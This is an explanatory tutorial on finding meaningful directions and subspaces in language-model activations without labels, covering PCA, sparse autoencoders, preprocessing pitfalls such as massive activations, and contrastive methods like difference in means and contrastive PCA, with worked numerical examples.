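# Finding meaningful subspaces in neural network activations without labels

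## Directions, subspaces and what it means to find them without labels

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the parameters of these steps until the network does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text. Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, but together they often track recognisable properties of the input, such as the sentiment of a review, the latitude of a city or the truth of a sentence. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which numbers track which properties.

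The standard way to find a meaningful direction or subspace needs labels. A researcher picks a property, labels a few thousand examples as having or lacking it, and trains a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the label from the network's activations. A probe can find only properties that someone thought to look for, and the labelling takes time. Unsupervised methods search the activations for structure first, and a person (or, lately, another model) then works out what the structure means. How much labour this saves depends on what a person still has to do for each method, and explaining that requires a little geometry.

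### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a list of d numbers, called an *activation*. An activation is a point in d-dimensional space, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

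Most work on language models uses activations from the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a running sum of a token's starting vector and everything each layer so far has added to it. A layer reads from the sum through a linear map, does its computation, and adds the result back. Information stays where a layer put it until a later layer cancels it. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, each work with only a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate subspaces without disturbing each other. *Talking Heads* found such channels in trained models, including a three-dimensional one in the small language model GPT-2.

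The choice of coordinates for the residual stream is arbitrary. If we rotated the whole space and rotated the weight matrices to match, the model would behave exactly the same but have completely different coordinates. So there is no point in asking what coordinate 512 means. Any meaning lies in directions that combine coordinates, and researchers have to find those directions.

### Directions, subspaces and projection

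A *direction* is a vector u of length one. The dot product u·x gives the component of an activation x along u, which researchers interpret as the strength of some property. When a property takes more than one number to describe, they use a *subspace*, the set of all linear combinations of several directions.

We can represent a k-dimensional subspace by a matrix U whose columns are k orthonormal directions in it, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. For an activation x, Uᵀx gives the k coordinates of x inside the subspace, and multiplying by U puts those coordinates back into the full space. Together, these two steps are the *projection* P = UUᵀ. Px is the part of the activation that lies in the subspace, and x − Px is the remainder. If x = (3, 2, 0.5) and the subspace is the plane of the first two axes, Px is (3, 2, 0) and the remainder is (0, 0, 0.5). Projecting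 a second time changes nothing, so P² = P.

Multiplying U by a k × k rotation Q leaves P unchanged, because (UQ)(UQ)ᵀ = UUᵀ. A method can therefore identify a subspace but leave the axes inside it arbitrary, and unlabelled data may not be enough to determine those axes.

Even the subspace for a concept may not be unique. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, looked for the subspace of gender in BERT, an older text model, using short biographies and two estimators. Both estimators used labels. A classifier could recover gender from either subspace as well as from the full activation, but almost no information about gender remained outside one subspace, while plenty remained outside the other. If there can be two good answers even with labels, a method without labels has no obvious way to choose between them.

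### Why a feature might be a direction

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, whatever the geometric form of the representation. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that networks represent features as directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write an activation as a weighted sum x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ measures how strongly the feature is present. The features may be complicated functions of the input; only the map from features to activation has to be linear.

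The best-known evidence that networks represent features as directions is arithmetic on word vectors, where king − man + woman gives a vector close to the one for queen. Linear features are also easier for a network to use. A neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the feature is a direction, and would need more steps otherwise. A network could still represent features in other ways.

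Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that much of the literature states the hypothesis too loosely to test. The strong version, that all features are directions, already has counterexamples, while no counterexample can refute the weak version, that some features are directions, because it doesn't specify which ones. They recommend tying each claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset, and separating the question of whether a property can be read linearly from the activations from the question of whether the network uses it.

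A probe tests only whether information can be read from an activation. Testing whether the model uses that information requires changing the activation. *Patching* replaces part of an activation with the value it takes on another input, to see whether the output changes accordingly, though the results can mislead. *Steering* changes an activation along a chosen direction or within a subspace in order to change the output.

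One example in the survey shows a risk of searching with labels. Researchers trained a small transformer on move records from the board game Othello, then probed it for the state of the board. Linear probes for black against white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for *my piece* against *your piece* reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but the obvious labels didn't match that representation. A method that needs no labels avoids this particular mistake because researchers don't have to choose the categories in advance.

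### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions can fit only d directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with d. In *superposition*, a network stores more features than the space has dimensions by giving them these almost orthogonal directions.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues deliberately produced superposition by training a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a false reading of about 0.31 on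 each neighbour, which is called interference. A network can tolerate interference when features are rare, because two neighbours are seldom active at once and the next nonlinear step can filter out small values.

In 2022, the paper described how far this carries over from toy networks to large models as an open question, though much later work assumes that it does. If it does, there are more features than axes, so no rotation of the axes can give every feature its own. This motivates the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, usually with many more entries than d.

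### When one direction is not enough

If we number the days of the week along a line from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday), Sunday and Monday are farthest apart, even though they are consecutive days. If we instead place day k on a circle, which needs two dimensions, at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), every day is next to its neighbours, and "two days later" is a rotation of about 103° from any starting day.

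Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circular features for weekdays and months by grouping the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned in GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. In their example, a feature combining latitude and longitude would not be irreducible, because the two are separate numbers that happen to occur together.

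They then tested whether the models use the circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, though not very reliably (31 and 29 right out of 49). When the experimenters moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average, the answer shifted towards the one that fitted the new day. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as swapping the entire activation. The circle can't be reduced to one direction, but it is still "linear" in a looser sense because it lies in a two-dimensional subspace.

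The model may not use the whole circle. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" leaned towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous ring of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) re-examined this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, using Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. Clock times moved the activation round the ring by at most 6.3°, while consecutive days were 44° to 60° apart. Modifiers unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. Steering along the ring from one day towards the next hardly changed the hour the model predicted. Since irrelevant words had a similar effect to clock times, the days are more convincingly read as seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle than as points on a continuous ring. These states still need two dimensions, but they don't support reading a meaning into every point of the curve drawn through them.

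### Principal component analysis, and why it is not enough

The oldest way to find directions without labels is *principal component analysis* (PCA). It uses the covariance matrix C, the average of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ over all activations x, where x̄ is their mean. The variance of the data along a unit vector u is uᵀCu. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance, and each later component is the direction with the largest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions are eigenvectors of C, and the variances along them are the corresponding eigenvalues.

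PCA can miss a concept when something else varies more. Suppose we have texts on many topics, some polite and some rude, and the concept of interest is politeness. Their activations, which we call the target activations, vary independently along a topic axis with variance 9, a politeness axis with variance 4, and a nearly empty axis with variance 0.1. The variance along a unit direction u = (a, b, c) is 9a² + 4b² + 0.1c², which is largest at a = 1, so the first principal component is the topic axis. Topic accounts for 69% of the total variance and politeness for 31%, but keeping only the first component discards politeness completely.

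Keeping two components preserves it here, but the output doesn't mark the second as the interesting one, and a real model has thousands of components to look through. Variance measures how much the texts differ along a direction, which has no fixed relation to what a researcher wants to know.

Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and seven days, and ran PCA on the activations at the day. The first component was clock time, and the weekdays formed a ring in the second and third. PCA did recover the ring, but recognizing it relied on already knowing to look for seven points in a circle.

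Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, measure the shortfall. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), rotates activation space until points have close neighbours within each of several orthogonal subspaces. They tested it on five cases in GPT-2 where earlier work had established what information the model passes along. They used patching to measure how far each piece of information was concentrated in a single subspace, with higher scores meaning more concentration. NDM averaged 0.71, two versions of PCA 0.38 and 0.32, and a random rotation 0.21, so PCA scored closer to the random rotation than to NDM. The comparison favours NDM somewhat, because the other methods had to use the subspace sizes that NDM had found.

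### What "unsupervised" leaves for people to do

Strictly, "without labels" means only that nobody labelled the individual examples. Human judgement can still influence the result in several other ways, and some methods use labels without calling them that. For example, a researcher might collect a set of polite texts and a set of rude texts, then look for the direction that separates them. This involves no classifier, but sorting the texts into two sets is labelling, at one bit per text. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that other factors that co-occur in contrastive data can contaminate the direction, a common problem with labels. If the polite texts are also longer, the direction will partly reflect length.

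Pairing is a subtler form of supervision. A dataset can pair a statement with its negation without labeling which is true. But whoever built the pair made sure that the two differ in truth and in little else, so the pairing still guides the method toward that difference.

The dataset determines what can vary, and therefore what any method can find. Engels and colleagues used arithmetic prompts that varied the day and the number of days but never mentioned the hour, and the circle appeared in the top two principal components at many layers. When Gupta and colleagues added 22 clock times, the circle dropped to the second and third components. The two studies did not use quite the same models and layers, so the comparison is loose, but the shift is in the direction that the three-axis example predicts.

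Researchers must also choose the number of units. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fit a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a model that divides activation space into regions, each with a centre and its own low-dimensional subspace. They tried 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten dimensions for each. In the model Gemma-2-2B, increasing the number of regions made them narrower, often built around a single word, while in Llama-3.1-8B most regions stayed thematic even at 32,000. What counts as one concept thus depends partly on the number of regions chosen and partly on the model. The block-sparse featurizer (BSF), a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose units are small subspaces, needs a block size in advance. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun set it to 16 for an image model and found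 that most blocks effectively used two to four dimensions, so researchers can at least detect when the block size is larger than needed.

The last step is naming the regions and directions. Each is a list of numbers, so somebody has to read the texts that activate it to work out what it represents. Shafran and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-mini, for part of this. It sorted regions into broad and narrow based on 25 sample texts from each, and they checked its answers against those of graduate students. This sorting is much easier than saying what a region represents.

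| Family of methods | Labels on examples | Pairing of examples | Choice of dataset | Number of units | Naming of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | One per text, through the sorting into two sets | Optional, but makes the contrast cleaner | Two sets that should differ only in the concept | How many directions to keep | Mostly settled in advance by the choice of sets |
| Consistency | None for the search; some outside knowledge to tell which end means "true" | Required: a statement with its negation | Statements that are clearly true or false | Usually one direction | Presumed in advance, then needs checking |
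| Clustering (MFA) | None | None | A broad collection of text | Number of regions, dimensions per region | Afterwards |
| Independence (NDM) | None | None | A sample of the model's activations | Starting size of the subspaces, threshold for merging them | Afterwards |
| Sparse dictionaries (SAE, BSF) | None | None | A broad collection of text or images | Dictionary size, degree of sparsity, block size for a BSF | Afterwards |

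Contrast and consistency methods start from a named concept and need examples prepared for it. The other three families need no prepared examples, but researchers cannot direct them at a particular concept. Naowarat and colleagues left PCA and sparse autoencoders out of their comparison because such methods may find a subspace that turns out to be interpretable, but cannot analyse a concept chosen beforehand. A researcher who wants to know where a model represents politeness, and has only a dictionary of 30,000 directions, has to search the dictionary, which may not contain a direction for politeness.

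## Choosing and preparing the activations

Each of these methods starts from a table with one activation per row. Researchers first have to decide which texts the rows come from, which layer and token to read, how many rows to collect and how to rescale the numbers. These choices don't require labels, but they affect what a method can find, and a bad one can produce a pattern that researchers could mistake for a discovery.

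### Which texts

A method can find only what varies in the sample, so the texts have to differ in the property of interest. That property also has to vary separately from other properties. If every polite text is formal and every rude one informal, nothing in the data distinguishes politeness from formality. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) notes the same limit for sparse dictionaries.

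One option is to write a template in which only one concept varies. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, filled templates with values of concepts such as temperature, age and colour, then ran PCA on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For many of the concepts, the activations traced smooth curves or surfaces. Plain PCA was enough because little else varied, but the template's writer must choose the concept in advance, which supplies much of the information a label would.

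The alternative is a broad collection of text. Shafran and colleagues used The Pile, a large public mixture of web pages, books, code and papers. Broad text can reveal properties that nobody thought to look for, but rare properties get little weight. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that a sparse autoencoder trained on broad text uses most of its limited dictionary for common patterns, leaving little room for specialised ones. In that paper, training on medical text alone gave more specific medical features than a general-purpose dictionary did.

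### How far the features depend on the texts

Peng and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect two dictionaries trained on different sets of texts to share the features that are common in both sets. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from one large fixed set. They prove that, under further conditions, a dictionary too small to hold all of these directions recovers the ones most prevalent in its training texts.

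To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders on five text distributions, using two models that each turn a whole text into one vector. The share of features that matched between two distributions ranged from 26 to 59%. For PCA it was mostly 0% and at most 15%, as expected, because PCA depends entirely on the covariance of its sample.

The range of 26 to 59% is hard to interpret without knowing how much two runs on the *same* texts would share. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights. With a dictionary of 131,000 directions on Llama 3 8B, just 30% of the features recurred. The two studies used different models, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but a feature that disappears on new text might also have disappeared in a second run on the old text. A comparison of datasets therefore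 needs to include a repeat run on the same data.

Some texts also make repeat runs agree less. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random start, using either text the model had generated itself or one of three sets of instructions and answers, a kind of text the model had not been tuned for. In Pythia 2.8B, the two runs shared 29% of their features on self-generated text, 22% on two of the instruction sets and 13% on the third. In the smaller Pythia 1.4B, they shared 61% on the third set and 71% on all the other texts.

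Self-generated text didn't beat ordinary web text, though Cho and colleagues had hoped it would do that too. In all five models where they tested this, at least one of two web collections gave slightly more agreement than self-generated text. These small differences mean little with only two random starts per condition. Still, the result gives no reason to avoid broad web text, and some reason to be careful with narrow collections in an unusual format.

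A subspace found with labels can also fail on new data. Naowarat and colleagues split their data into three parts, estimating the subspace on one, training a classifier on another and testing on the last. One of their estimators, LEACE, guarantees that no information about the concept leaks outside the subspace, but only on the data used to fit it, and some did leak on unseen data. In the speech model HuBERT, all five estimators failed to find a subspace that properly contained speaker identity for new speakers. A method without labels has no better protection against this, so it is worth holding back texts from a different source and checking whether the subspace still separates them in the same way.

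### How many activations

Shafran and colleagues trained each mixture of factor analysers on 100 million activations and used a random 4 million of them to place the initial centres. PCA needs far fewer, but still more activations than dimensions. With 1,000 activations in a 4,096-dimensional space, at most 999 principal components can have nonzero variance, and the other 3,097 appear to have none only because the sample is small.

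Sparse autoencoders need much more data if the goal is to name individual features than if it is only to reconstruct activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared runs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference run on 500 million, keeping the number of training steps fixed. On Gemma-2-2B, 25 million were generally enough to get close to the reference in reconstruction. But in one type of sparse autoencoder, the share of features that closely matched a feature of the reference run was only 2% at 5 million, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. In another type, it rose from 28% to 47%.

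Ghosh and colleagues also compared random sampling with a method that repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already selected. A language model could describe the second method's features better in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. The second method also selected longer activations, with an average length 29% higher in the smallest sample. Random sampling is the safer default because it keeps the frequencies of the original text.

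### Which layer and which token

No layer is best for every property. The first layers mostly reflect the current token and the last ones increasingly reflect the prediction of the next token, so researchers tend to work in between. Shafran and colleagues used layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, roughly a quarter and two thirds of the way through each model. Ghosh and colleagues stayed near the middle. Reading two layers takes little more work than reading one and shows whether a result holds at both. The position within the layer also matters. Huang and Hahn distinguish the residual stream after the attention step from the residual stream after the feed-forward step that follows it.

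Using every token gives the most data, but much of the variation then comes from which word the model is processing. A cluster that contains only commas, or only tokens from the start of a text, probably reflects token identity or position. For a property of a particular word, such as a weekday, the activation at that word makes more sense. For a property of the whole text, the last token is a common choice because, in a model that processes text from left to right, it is the only token with access to the whole text. The texts should then all end in the same token, or the activations will partly reflect differences such as that between a full stop and a question mark. The choice of token also affects contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a direction that classifies statements and their negations consistently.

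Averaging over all tokens avoids choosing one, but if only one token in 50 carries the property, the average shrinks its contribution by a factor of 50. Text length also affects how widely the averages scatter. If the tokens varied independently, averages over 10 tokens would scatter about 3.2 times as widely as averages over 100, so short texts would end up at the edges and long ones in the middle. Clusters that follow text length are a sign of this, and the simplest check is to plot the length and token position of the examples in each cluster.

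### Centring and distance

*Centring* subtracts the sample mean from every activation. This removes the large offset that activations often share, which hides their differences. For example, a = (100, 1, 0) and b = (100, 0, 1) have a dot product of 10,000, and each has squared length 10,001. Their cosine similarity is therefore 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, so they point in almost the same direction. Subtracting their mean, (100, 0.5, 0.5), leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

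Centring two distinct points always puts them on opposite sides of their midpoint, so their similarity is exactly −1 only because there are two of them. In a large sample, centring lets the similarities spread out instead of bunching near 1.

The Euclidean distance between a and b is √2 both before and after centring. A shared offset therefore affects methods that rely on cosine similarity but not those that rely on Euclidean distance. Cosine similarity also ignores length, which helps if the strength of a property is irrelevant but loses information if the strength matters. Huang and Hahn used Euclidean distance in neighbour distance minimisation because cosine similarity did worse in preliminary experiments on toy networks.

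Centring removes whatever the whole sample has in common. Centring each group separately also removes the average difference between groups. For example, if researchers subtract the mean of the polite texts from the polite texts and the mean of the rude texts from the rude texts, they lose the average difference between polite and rude, which may be what they wanted to find. Contrast-consistent search normalises the two halves of its contrast pairs separately on purpose, to remove differences in wording. New data should be centred with the original mean, since a new mean would hide any shift between the datasets.

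### Massive activations

Centring doesn't help with huge values that only a few tokens have. Transformers regularly produce these *massive activations*. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes them as extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens, often several orders of magnitude above normal. The affected coordinates spike together, in nearly fixed ratios. The affected tokens are mostly delimiters or the first token in the text, according to earlier work that *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) summarises.

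One or two early steps of the model write these values into the residual stream, where they stay until late steps add values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, they appear at layer 7 and disappear in the last two layers, so layers a third and two thirds of the way through are both affected. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) similarly traces their appearance to a single layer, after which their direction stays stable. Sun and colleagues found that the normalisation before each later step turns the affected tokens into nearly constant vectors, which work like extra parameters and carry little information about the text.

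A few tokens with very large activations can dominate the variance. Suppose one token in 1,000 has the value 1,000 along some direction and all the others have 0. The mean is 1, so centring changes almost nothing, and the variance along that direction is 0.001 × 0.999 × 1,000², or 999. If all other directions have a combined variance of 100, this one accounts for about 91% of the total.

Real models can be even more extreme. Delisle and Tan (2026) examined ten models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and found that the first principal component explained 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. A researcher who gets nearly the same first component from legal documents and from children's stories has probably found massive activations. Massive activations can also make a text's average activation depend on its length, because a value of 1,000 on the first token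 adds 100 to the average of a 10-token text but only 10 to the average of a 100-token text.

Dominant components also make sparse autoencoders look better than they are. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in a second run, because each run reconstructed the dominant component from different directions.

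The simplest remedy is to drop the first token of every text. In Llama-3.1-8B this cut the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. Ghosh and colleagues removed the start token and also discarded any activation longer than ten times a reference length. Delisle and Tan kept every token but subtracted the first component. They trained on x − v₁v₁ᵀx, where v₁ is the component's direction, and then added the component back to the output. In affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred between runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The subtraction also removes anything else that lies along v₁, so it makes sense to check first which tokens have the large values.

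### Scaling and whitening

Dividing all activations by one constant changes only the units. Dividing each activation by its own length puts them all on a sphere and discards any information in the length. This can be reasonable, because many transformers apply a similar normalisation to the residual stream before passing it to each attention or MLP layer. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is harder to justify, because the result depends on the model's arbitrary choice of axes.

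*Whitening* goes further, removing all correlations and giving every direction the same variance. If μ is the mean, E the matrix of principal directions and D the diagonal matrix of their variances, the whitened activation is z = D^(−1/2)Eᵀ(x − μ). In the earlier example with axes for topic and politeness, whitening sets all three variances to 1. Topic no longer dominates politeness, but the third axis, which had almost no variance and may be only noise, now has as much weight as the other two. Whitening before PCA is pointless because PCA ranks directions by variance, and the variances are now all equal. Whitening also changes distances, so a circle in the original space can become an ellipse.

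Whitening doesn't solve the problem of massive activations either. The tokens with the value 1,000 in the example above would still lie about 32 standard deviations from the mean. Whitening also divides by zero in directions where a small sample has no variance, so researchers add a small constant to each variance or drop those directions.

There is some evidence that whitening is worthwhile for sparse autoencoders. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) trained 40 configurations on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with and without whitening. In both types of sparse autoencoder, whitening raised the accuracy of classifiers that use a single feature from about 0.76 to 0.81, but reduced the share of variance explained by about four percentage points. It also improved two tests of whether features separate different concepts, but only in the older type,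 which penalises the total strength of the active features. On one of these tests, the older type's score rose from 0.02 to 0.10, still below the 0.14 that the other type scored without whitening.

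## Extracting a subspace by contrasting two sets of inputs

Researchers can search for a specific concept, such as politeness, by contrasting two sets of texts. Rescaling activations doesn't allow this, though it does change which directions PCA ranks first. Once researchers have sorted the texts into two sets, most contrast methods need only averages or a single matrix decomposition.

### Difference in means

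If the polite texts have mean activation μ₁ and the rude texts have mean μ₀, the *difference in means* is μ₁ − μ₀. Dividing it by its length gives a direction. Steering researchers often call this method contrastive activation addition, because adding this vector to the activations during generation pushes the output towards the concept.

The method assumes that the concept moves the average activation and that all other differences between the two sets average out. It returns one direction and ignores how the activations spread around their means, so it is poorly suited to finding structures like the circle of weekdays. If a set of texts mentions all seven days equally often, their points average to the centre of the circle, and the difference in means contains no information about the circle.

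Small sets also make the estimated direction noisy. Suppose politeness shifts the mean by 2, and activations have variance 1 along each of 4,096 axes. With 100 texts per set, the random errors in the two means combine into a vector of length about 9, so the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.22 with the true one. With 10,000 texts per set, the similarity is about 0.91. Real activations spread less evenly, so the numbers will differ, but an easy check for this problem is to split each set in half and compare the directions estimated from the two halves.

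The difference in means is still the natural method to try first for a concept that one direction can describe. It has no settings to tune, and a more complicated method is justified only if it performs better.

### Confounds in the two sets

More data reduces noise but doesn't remove confounds. Suppose again that politeness shifts activations by 2 along the politeness axis. Each text is about either cooking, at +3 on the topic axis, or law, at −3. Cooking makes up 90% of the polite texts but 50% of the rude ones. The average topic value is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 in the polite set and 0 in the rude set, so the difference in means is 2.4 along the topic axis and 2 along the politeness axis. Its cosine similarity is 2/√(2.4² + 2²), or 0.64, with politeness and 0.77 with topic. The extracted direction is therefore closer to topic than to politeness, and adding more texts in the same proportions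 would only estimate it more precisely.

If researchers know about the topics, they can balance them, or average within each topic before averaging across topics. Confounds nobody thought of are harder to remove, but contrast pairs help. If every polite text has a rude version on the same topic, topic cancels within each pair, even when 90% of the pairs are about cooking. Anything else the two versions share also cancels, even if nobody has noticed it.

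Pairing can't cancel a difference that appears in every pair, such as length when the polite version is always longer. A language model can write thousands of pairs quickly, but it may give all the polite versions the same recognisable style.

### PCA on paired differences

Pairs also let researchers look for more than one direction. *Representation engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) popularised running PCA on the differences within pairs. For each pair, we compute dᵢ = xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻, where xᵢ⁺ is the activation for the text with the concept and xᵢ⁻ is the activation for its partner. We then find the unit vector u that maximises the average of (uᵀdᵢ)². This average equals the square of the mean difference along u plus the variance of the differences along u.

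Centring the differences can remove the feature that the pairs were meant to isolate. Suppose every pair differs by exactly 2 in politeness, while the differences in wording have mean 0 and variance 2.25. Without centring, PCA ranks directions by their mean squared difference, which is 4 for politeness and 2.25 for wording, so politeness comes first. Ordinary PCA subtracts the mean difference, which reduces politeness to 0 and puts wording first. To avoid this, researchers can skip the centring or swap the two texts in a random half of the pairs. Swapping brings the mean difference close to zero without changing any of the squares.

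Even without centring, wording would be the first component if its differences had variance 9, because 9 is more than 4. The difference in means would still point along politeness, since the wording differences average to zero. PCA on differences is therefore worth the risk mainly when pairs differ in several ways, as translations into ten different languages do. It assumes that the concept accounts for more of the differences than anything else that changes within pairs. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so researchers need the mean difference, or a few known examples, to tell which end is polite.

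A related method, which doesn't need pairs, subtracts the mean of the other set from each target activation and takes the leading direction of the results. This direction depends on the spread within the target set as well as the shift between the sets. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) used this method as one of its baselines for steering three language models towards personality traits. The method scored between 68.8 and 75.8 out of 100, while the difference in means scored between 75.2 and 77.2.

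### Contrastive PCA

*Contrastive PCA*, which Abid and colleagues introduced in 2018, also works without pairs, but it compares variances instead of means. It needs a target set, in which the concept varies, and a background set, which varies in the same uninteresting ways but much less in the concept. Hawke, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Contrastive Dimension Reduction*, a review of the whole family. Researchers centre each set separately, compute the covariance matrices C_target and C_background, and take the top eigenvectors of

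C_target − γC_background.

For a unit vector u, this matrix gives the target variance along u minus γ times the background variance along u. A larger γ penalizes directions with high background variance more heavily.

In the standard demonstration of contrastive PCA, the target set consists of handwritten zeros and ones superimposed on photographs of grass, and the background set consists of grass alone. Most of the variance in the target images comes from the grass, but contrastive PCA separates the zeros from the ones. The researcher only has to know which set contains digits, not which digit is in each image. In a second example, from Hawke and colleagues, the target set was 270 measurements of protein levels in mice that had received shock therapy, and the background set was 135 measurements from untreated mice. Contrastive PCA separated the mice with Down syndrome from the others, a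 division that plain PCA would have obscured.

In the earlier politeness example, the target variances were 9 along the topic axis, 4 along the politeness axis and 0.1 along a nearly empty axis. Suppose a background set of business letters covers the same topics but varies less in politeness, with variances of 9, 1 and 0.01 along the same axes. The contrastive variances are then 9 − 9γ, 4 − γ and 0.1 − 0.01γ.

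| γ | Topic | Politeness | Nearly empty axis | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4 | 0.1 | Topic |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.095 | Topic |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.09 | Politeness |
| 3 | −18 | 1 | 0.07 | Politeness |
| 5 | −36 | −1 | 0.05 | Nearly empty axis |

Politeness ranks above topic once γ exceeds 0.625, where 4 − γ = 9 − 9γ. The nearly empty axis ranks above politeness once γ exceeds about 3.94. At γ = 0 the method is ordinary PCA on the target set, and when γ is too large it returns noise.

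Severson, Ghosh and Ng (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning with Contrastive Latent Variable Models*, explain that as γ goes to infinity, so does the penalty on any direction with background variance. Contrastive PCA then first projects the target activations onto the directions where the background has no variance, and runs PCA on the result. If the background has fewer activations than dimensions, this confines the search to directions that appear to have no background variance only because the sample is small.

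There is no accepted rule for choosing γ. Hawke and colleagues complain that papers on these methods offer little guidance beyond trying a grid of values, and that two researchers with similar data could get different results through tuning alone. It is sensible to try several values and check whether the leading direction stays the same over a wide range, as politeness does here between 0.625 and 3.94. But stability doesn't prove that a direction is meaningful, since the nearly empty axis is just as stable above 3.94.

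### Choosing the target and the background

Contrastive PCA centres each set separately, which discards the difference between their means. If the target set were uniformly polite texts and the background uniformly rude ones, it would miss politeness, because politeness would not vary within either set. Those sets would suit the difference-in-means method, but contrastive PCA needs a target set with both polite and rude texts.

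The background needs to contain the variation that researchers want to remove. If the business letters were all about one topic, so that topic variance was 0, topic's contrastive variance would stay at 9 for every γ and topic would always rank first. The background also needs to lack most of the variation that researchers want to find. If politeness varied as much in the letters as in the target set, its contrastive variance would be 4 − 4γ, and no value of γ would rank it first. For γ under 1, this is below topic's 9 − 9γ, and for γ above 1, both are negative, so the nearly empty axis ranks first.

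Statistical tests can help with choosing the background set and the number of components. Hawke and colleagues describe one that checks whether a candidate background has directions of variation that the target set lacks, which would make it unsuitable. Another estimates how many directions are unique to the target by finding the main subspace of each set, computing the angles between the two subspaces, and counting the large ones. This helps with choosing the number of components, but it can miss directions that contrastive PCA would find, where both sets vary but the target varies more. In the example, the background also varies along the politeness axis, though less than the target does, so a test for unique directions could find none.

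### Versions without γ

*Generalised contrastive PCA*, which de Oliveira and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes γ by comparing relative variances. For one direction u, it maximises

uᵀ(C_target − C_background)u / uᵀ(C_target + C_background)u.

The score runs from −1, when all the variance along u is in the background, to 1, when it is all in the target. Swapping the two sets changes only the sign. Two variants maximise a ratio with only the background variance in the denominator. The numerator is the target variance in one and the target variance minus the background variance in the other.

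Noise is still a problem without γ. In the example, the generalised score is 0 for topic, 3/5 = 0.6 for politeness, and 0.09/0.11 = 0.82 for the nearly empty axis. In the same order, the ratio variant gives 1, 4 and 10, and the fractional increase gives 0, 3 and 9. All three put the nearly empty axis first, because a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 is proportionally larger than a rise from 1 to 4. Adding 0.1 to every variance in both sets lowers the generalised score to 0.29 for the nearly empty axis but only to 0.58 for politeness, which puts politeness first. However, someone has to choose that constant.

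The generalised version makes sense when the concept may have a small variance and the samples are large enough to measure small variances accurately. Ordinary contrastive PCA with a moderate γ is safer when there are few activations or many directions that contain mostly noise.

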